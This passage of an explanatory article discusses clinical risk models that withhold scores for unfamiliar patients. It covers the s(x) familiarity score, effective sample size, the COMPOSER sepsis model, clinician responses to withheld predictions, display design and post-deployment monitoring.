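| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients) | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
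| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate decision trees) | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

The highest figure for logistic regression is almost three times the number of patients in the data. Values that high occurred only for patients with a very low predicted risk. At the other extreme, the typical random forest prediction was as precise as an average over four patients. The forest used default settings, so tuning might have improved its precision.

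A low effective sample size can therefore result from an unstable model as well as from an unusual patient. This makes effective sample size useful for comparing models whose average performance looks the same. The score s(x) cannot be used for this because, for a given reference set, variables and kernel, a patient's s(x) is the same whichever of the five models produces the risk.

The two measures also respond to different variables. Effective sample size depends only on the variables the risk model uses, so a sodium of 110 mmol/l does not affect it if the model leaves out sodium, but the designer of s(x) can add sodium to the comparison. Neither measure can detect a new disease that leaves all the recorded variables in their usual ranges, nor can the unreliability score.

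## What abstention does for patient care

An unsupported risk score looks like any other on screen, so a clinician may rely on it even if it is misleading. Withholding the score protects the patient in that case. It also prompts the second look that Kompa and colleagues recommend. Abstentions show where a model lacks data. If a third of one month's abstentions are for patients on dialysis, the hospital knows to collect more records from such patients.

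A model trained to abstain from its own likely mistakes may still score patients unlike those in its training data. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles, including some that could abstain. On two skin conditions missing from the training data, the classifiers that could abstain did so no more often than on melanoma. This result favours a separate familiarity check, though it comes from photographs rather than patient records.

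### How clinicians respond to a missing prediction

Simulations of abstention usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as if the model did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician chose treatments for patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each of which has its own treatment.

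Clinicians saw the first three cases without AI predictions. For the other six, some clinicians saw a prediction for every cause, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction. The table covers only the causes the AI predicted wrongly, apart from a few correct predictions that the researchers deliberately included.

| Setting | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
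|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the predictions still on screen may have drawn attention away from the missing one, which could not happen with a model that gives a single risk.

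The benefit is also uncertain. The researchers compared each AI setting only with the setting without AI, so they did not report whether the five-point gain from withholding wrong predictions was statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

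The experiment also used an unrealistically good abstention rule. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. If seeing a correct prediction would raise accuracy to 70%, withholding a wrong prediction gains 5 points and withholding a correct one loses 15, so abstention helps only if more than three quarters of the withheld predictions are wrong. In the earlier example of a hospital where 1% of patients are unfamiliar, a 5% false rejection rate meant that only one abstention in seven was for an unfamiliar patient.

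### The fallback assessment

When a model abstains, the patient has to be assessed another way. This helps only if the other assessment is better than the withheld score and comes soon enough to affect care. For a patient with a suspected heart attack, it might be a cardiologist's judgement or a further test. An older, simpler risk score may not be a safe fallback, because its training population may also have included few similar patients.

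A trial of Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease shows how a poor fallback can burden patients. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The software rejected photographs of the retina that were blurred or had dark areas. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, and staff told the patients to come back, although some could not easily take another day off work.

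The trial's original rule was to refer every patient with a rejected image to an ophthalmologist. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed this rule so that eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records. The change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The software rejected these images for poor quality, not because the patients were unfamiliar, but any withheld result can cause the same delays.

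### COMPOSER and its indeterminate cases

COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, is the best-documented clinical model that abstains on unfamiliar patients. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested the model on hospital records from 515,720 patients at two American medical centres (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour in intensive care units and emergency departments, and labels a patient "indeterminate" when their data differ too much from its stored examples.

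COMPOSER compresses a patient's measurements into a short list of features and compares them with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it adds up the cosine similarities between the new patient and all the stored examples, then finds the share of stored examples whose own total is no higher than the new patient's. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER withholds the risk score.

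COMPOSER's test differs from the maximum kernel activation, s(x). It adds up all the similarities, so one close match is not enough for a patient to be scored, and it uses cosine similarity, which ignores how extreme a patient is. It also compares patients using features from a network trained to predict sepsis, which may discard other information. COMPOSER is therefore evidence about abstention in hospitals, but not about how well s(x) detects unfamiliar patients.

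The table gives the share of hourly predictions that COMPOSER withheld across the test groups.

| Setting | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

These shares are far above 5%, even though some of the test patients came from the hospital that supplied the training data. The likely reason is that the researchers selected the reference examples by how many measurements were missing and how accurately the model predicted the outcome, rather than sampling familiar patients at random. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best sepsis predictions. An ordinary patient with many missing values could therefore look unfamiliar, and the 5% setting did not limit false rejections.

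In the typical test group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld during the hours that counted as septic. A shorter gap can still matter, because in one group of emergency patients, half of COMPOSER's alarms came no more than 2.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics. If a withheld score led to a two-hour review, most of that lead would be gone.

At the second medical centre, COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network. Some of this reduction may have come from other differences between the models, such as the lower weight COMPOSER gives to old measurements.

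Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by whether the underlying risk is high or low and by how much data is missing. Staff could then order the missing tests for some patients and review others directly.

### Whether abstention improved survival

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when two emergency departments in San Diego started using COMPOSER in December 2022. When a patient's risk exceeded a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

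After the launch, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for season, severity of illness and other factors projected that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. Staff completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a projected 48.4%.

More than half of the estimated 1.9-point reduction in mortality comes from that projection, which assumes the death rate would otherwise have risen from the 10.3% recorded before the launch. The reduction was statistically significant in only one of the two departments. There was no comparison group from the same period, and the launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis.

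Even if COMPOSER did save lives, this study design cannot show whether abstention contributed. All the patients after the launch had the complete system, and none had the same model without abstention. Boussina and colleagues describe an alert for high scores but no message for indeterminate patients, so a nurse apparently could not tell an indeterminate patient from a low-risk one. If a patient has sepsis, the only effect this kind of abstention can have is to remove a warning.

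Abstention could still have helped indirectly, because nurses may take alerts more seriously when fewer are false. Nurses in the study closed only 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and for more than half they said they would notify a doctor immediately. But the study did not compare these responses with responses to a version that raised more false alarms, and it did not examine patients without sepsis, who would benefit most from fewer false alarms.

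A fair test would randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with or without abstention and follow everyone, including those without sepsis. It would need to be large, because the two groups would get different alerts only when COMPOSER withheld a score high enough to trigger one.

### What the clinician should see

A blank space or a missing alert is easy to mistake for a low risk. The display should therefore state that the model has not assessed the patient's risk and explain why. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, a study of 23 professionals and a COVID-19 decision tool, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which variables contributed to it.

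For s(x), a program can show the nearest reference patient and how much each variable contributes to the squared distance. The table shows both for two patients from the running example.

| | Aged 67, creatinine 1.1 mg/dl mistyped as 97 | Aged 100, creatinine 3.3 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest reference patient | Aged 50, creatinine 1.5 | Aged 70, creatinine 1.2 |
| Contribution of age | 3% | 59% |
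| Contribution of creatinine | 97% | 41% |
| Sensible next step | Check the creatinine entry | Ask a senior clinician to assess the patient |

A nurse could correct the first record within a minute and get a score. The second patient is unusual in both variables, so rechecking the entries probably won't help. With dozens of variables, the display would need to show only the few largest contributions. It should also round or summarise the reference patient's values, because they are another person's medical data.

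It is less clear whether to show the withheld score as well. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong predictions misled clinicians, which is a reason to hide the score. However, Shashikumar and colleagues cite a study in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes. A hospital could try both versions and compare clinicians' decisions.

The software should store the score even if the clinician does not see it, because otherwise nobody can later check whether the withheld scores would have been wrong. The log should also contain s(x), the threshold, the nearest reference patient, the reviewer's decision, how long the review took and the patient's outcome. Shashikumar and colleagues propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and updating the model when that share changes.

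### When physicians can review only a few cases

Physicians may not have time to review every withheld score. *CHILD* (Clinical Human-In-the-Loop Decision; Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for medical images. It works with an existing detector of unfamiliar cases and sends at most 5% of cases to a physician for review as they arrive. These cases lie near the estimated boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ones, mostly on the side where the detector would accept them.

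The physician gives a diagnosis, and the program stores the image's features as either familiar or unfamiliar. For each later image, it finds the stored case with the highest cosine similarity. It raises the image's familiarity score if that case is familiar and lowers it if that case is unfamiliar, with a larger change when the match is very close. Like s(x), this adjustment depends on the single best match, but it also uses confirmed examples of unfamiliar cases.

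On four sets of skin and tissue images, CHILD raised the average AUROC of the best existing detector from 0.755 to 0.819. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 73% to 60%, so most still passed. On one set of tissue images the share fell from 51% to 22%, but on another it fell only from 78% to 77%.

Reviewing cases mattered more than how they were chosen. When the program picked cases at random but otherwise worked the same way, 63% of unfamiliar images were wrongly accepted and the AUROC was 0.814. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit by reviewing a random sample, which would also give an unbiased estimate of how often the model is used on unfamiliar patients.

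Ye and colleagues used the labels in the image collections in place of physicians, so their results assume that every review is correct. In practice, one wrong diagnosis could lead to errors on every similar image that follows. They also measured only detection, not whether patients received better care.

### Selective estimates from echocardiograms

Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, examined how much accuracy a model gains by abstaining. They tested EchoNet and PanEcho, two models that estimate ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a low value is a sign of heart failure.

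Their program uses features from inside a neural network to find the most similar past videos, then predicts the model's error from its errors on those videos. It withholds the estimate if the predicted error is too large. By contrast, s(x) measures how close the best match is and needs no record of past errors. A video unlike any other still has nearest neighbours, so their program could predict a low error for it.

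The table shows the average error, in percentage points of ejection fraction, with the features that worked best.

| Share of examinations given an estimate | EchoNet | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

Withholding half of the estimates reduced the average error by less than one point for either model. Withholding a tenth did not reduce the error of PanEcho, which was trained on far more videos than EchoNet and for many tasks. Kabra and colleagues suggest that PanEcho's errors are more scattered and therefore harder to predict from similar cases. Part of EchoNet's improvement may come from the choice of video rather than from abstention. The program used the most promising video from each examination, while the figure for all examinations averages the estimates from every video.

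The method was more useful for finding groups of patients on whom the models failed. EchoNet's average error was 14.8 points on scans that used a contrast agent to make the heart easier to see. Its estimates for these scans stayed between about 50% and 70% regardless of the true value, so they looked normal. EchoNet's training videos included no contrast scans, a gap that the abstention research revealed.

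Patients with obesity accounted for about half of the examinations with contrast scans and 29% of the others. Patients in another group with large errors, which consisted mostly of poor views of the heart, were almost eight years older on average. Both groups had lower ejection fractions than average. Abstention would therefore prevent falsely reassuring results, but it would also send more of the sicker patients to manual measurement, and they could wait longer if staff were short.

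If a model abstains from estimating ejection fraction, a specialist can measure it from the same examination instead, but nobody can measure a patient's risk of death within 30 days this way. The study also used past records from a single hospital, so it does not show how abstention would affect diagnosis or waiting times.

### Errors that pass the familiarity check

A high s(x) shows only that the reference set contains a similar patient. The predicted risk can still be wrong or of little use, and critics of abstention can fairly object that a released score may look safer than it is. A familiarity check is one safeguard among several, and other errors need their own checks.

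Some patients are familiar to the model but have outcomes that are hard to predict. s(x) does not detect them because it measures distance, not ambiguity. One remedy is to flag them separately. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model of death from sepsis that flags a patient for clinician review when it can rule out neither survival nor death. In *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, ignoring uncertain predictions raised accuracy but left fewer patients with a usable prediction. A model that reports probabilities can instead report a risk near 50% along with its effective sample size.

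New information can also help with these patients. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER for patients with predicted risks between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms were common. The model searches clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. On past records, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 23% to 53%, while the share of sepsis cases detected hardly changed. The system has to wait for a clinical note, which can delay an alert. Its effect on care is unknown because the researchers ran it without showing the alerts to staff.

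A new treatment that halves the death rate leaves s(x) unchanged, so to detect the change the hospital has to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes, which takes time. Suppose the true risk falls from 12% to 6%. Among 50 patients, the model would predict six deaths and about three would occur, but three or fewer would also occur 13% of the time if the risk were still 12%. Among 500 patients, 30 deaths instead of the predicted 60 would be clear evidence that the risk had fallen.

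The San Diego team monitors COMPOSER in this way. A dashboard tracks the typical value of every input, and staff regularly check how many sepsis cases the model detects and how many of its alarms are correct. If performance falls below set limits, they retrain the model. Staff could notice a change of laboratory units from the dashboard, but they could detect the effect of a new treatment only by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes.

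Abstention can miss a data-entry error when the wrong value is plausible. Suppose a 65-year-old has a creatinine of 4.1 mg/dl and a nurse types 1.4. With the three reference patients from the running example, the correct value gives s(x) = 0.01 and the wrong one gives 0.83. If the threshold for s(x) is 0.5, the program would withhold the score for the correct record and release it for the wrong one. The mistake also lowers the logistic model's predicted risk from 63% to 25%. Transferring results directly from the laboratory would prevent this error, and comparing each value with the patient's earlier results could detect it.

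Someone who can edit a record and knows the reference set can copy a reference patient's values and get s(x) = 1. Someone who doesn't know the reference set could try different values until the program releases a score. Kabra and colleagues warn that changes to an image too small to see can greatly alter a network's output, and that a check based on image features may not detect them. The hospital needs to restrict who can edit patient records, log every change and compare the records with the laboratory's original results. It should also limit repeated queries and avoid displaying a reference patient's exact values, which would show an attacker what to copy.
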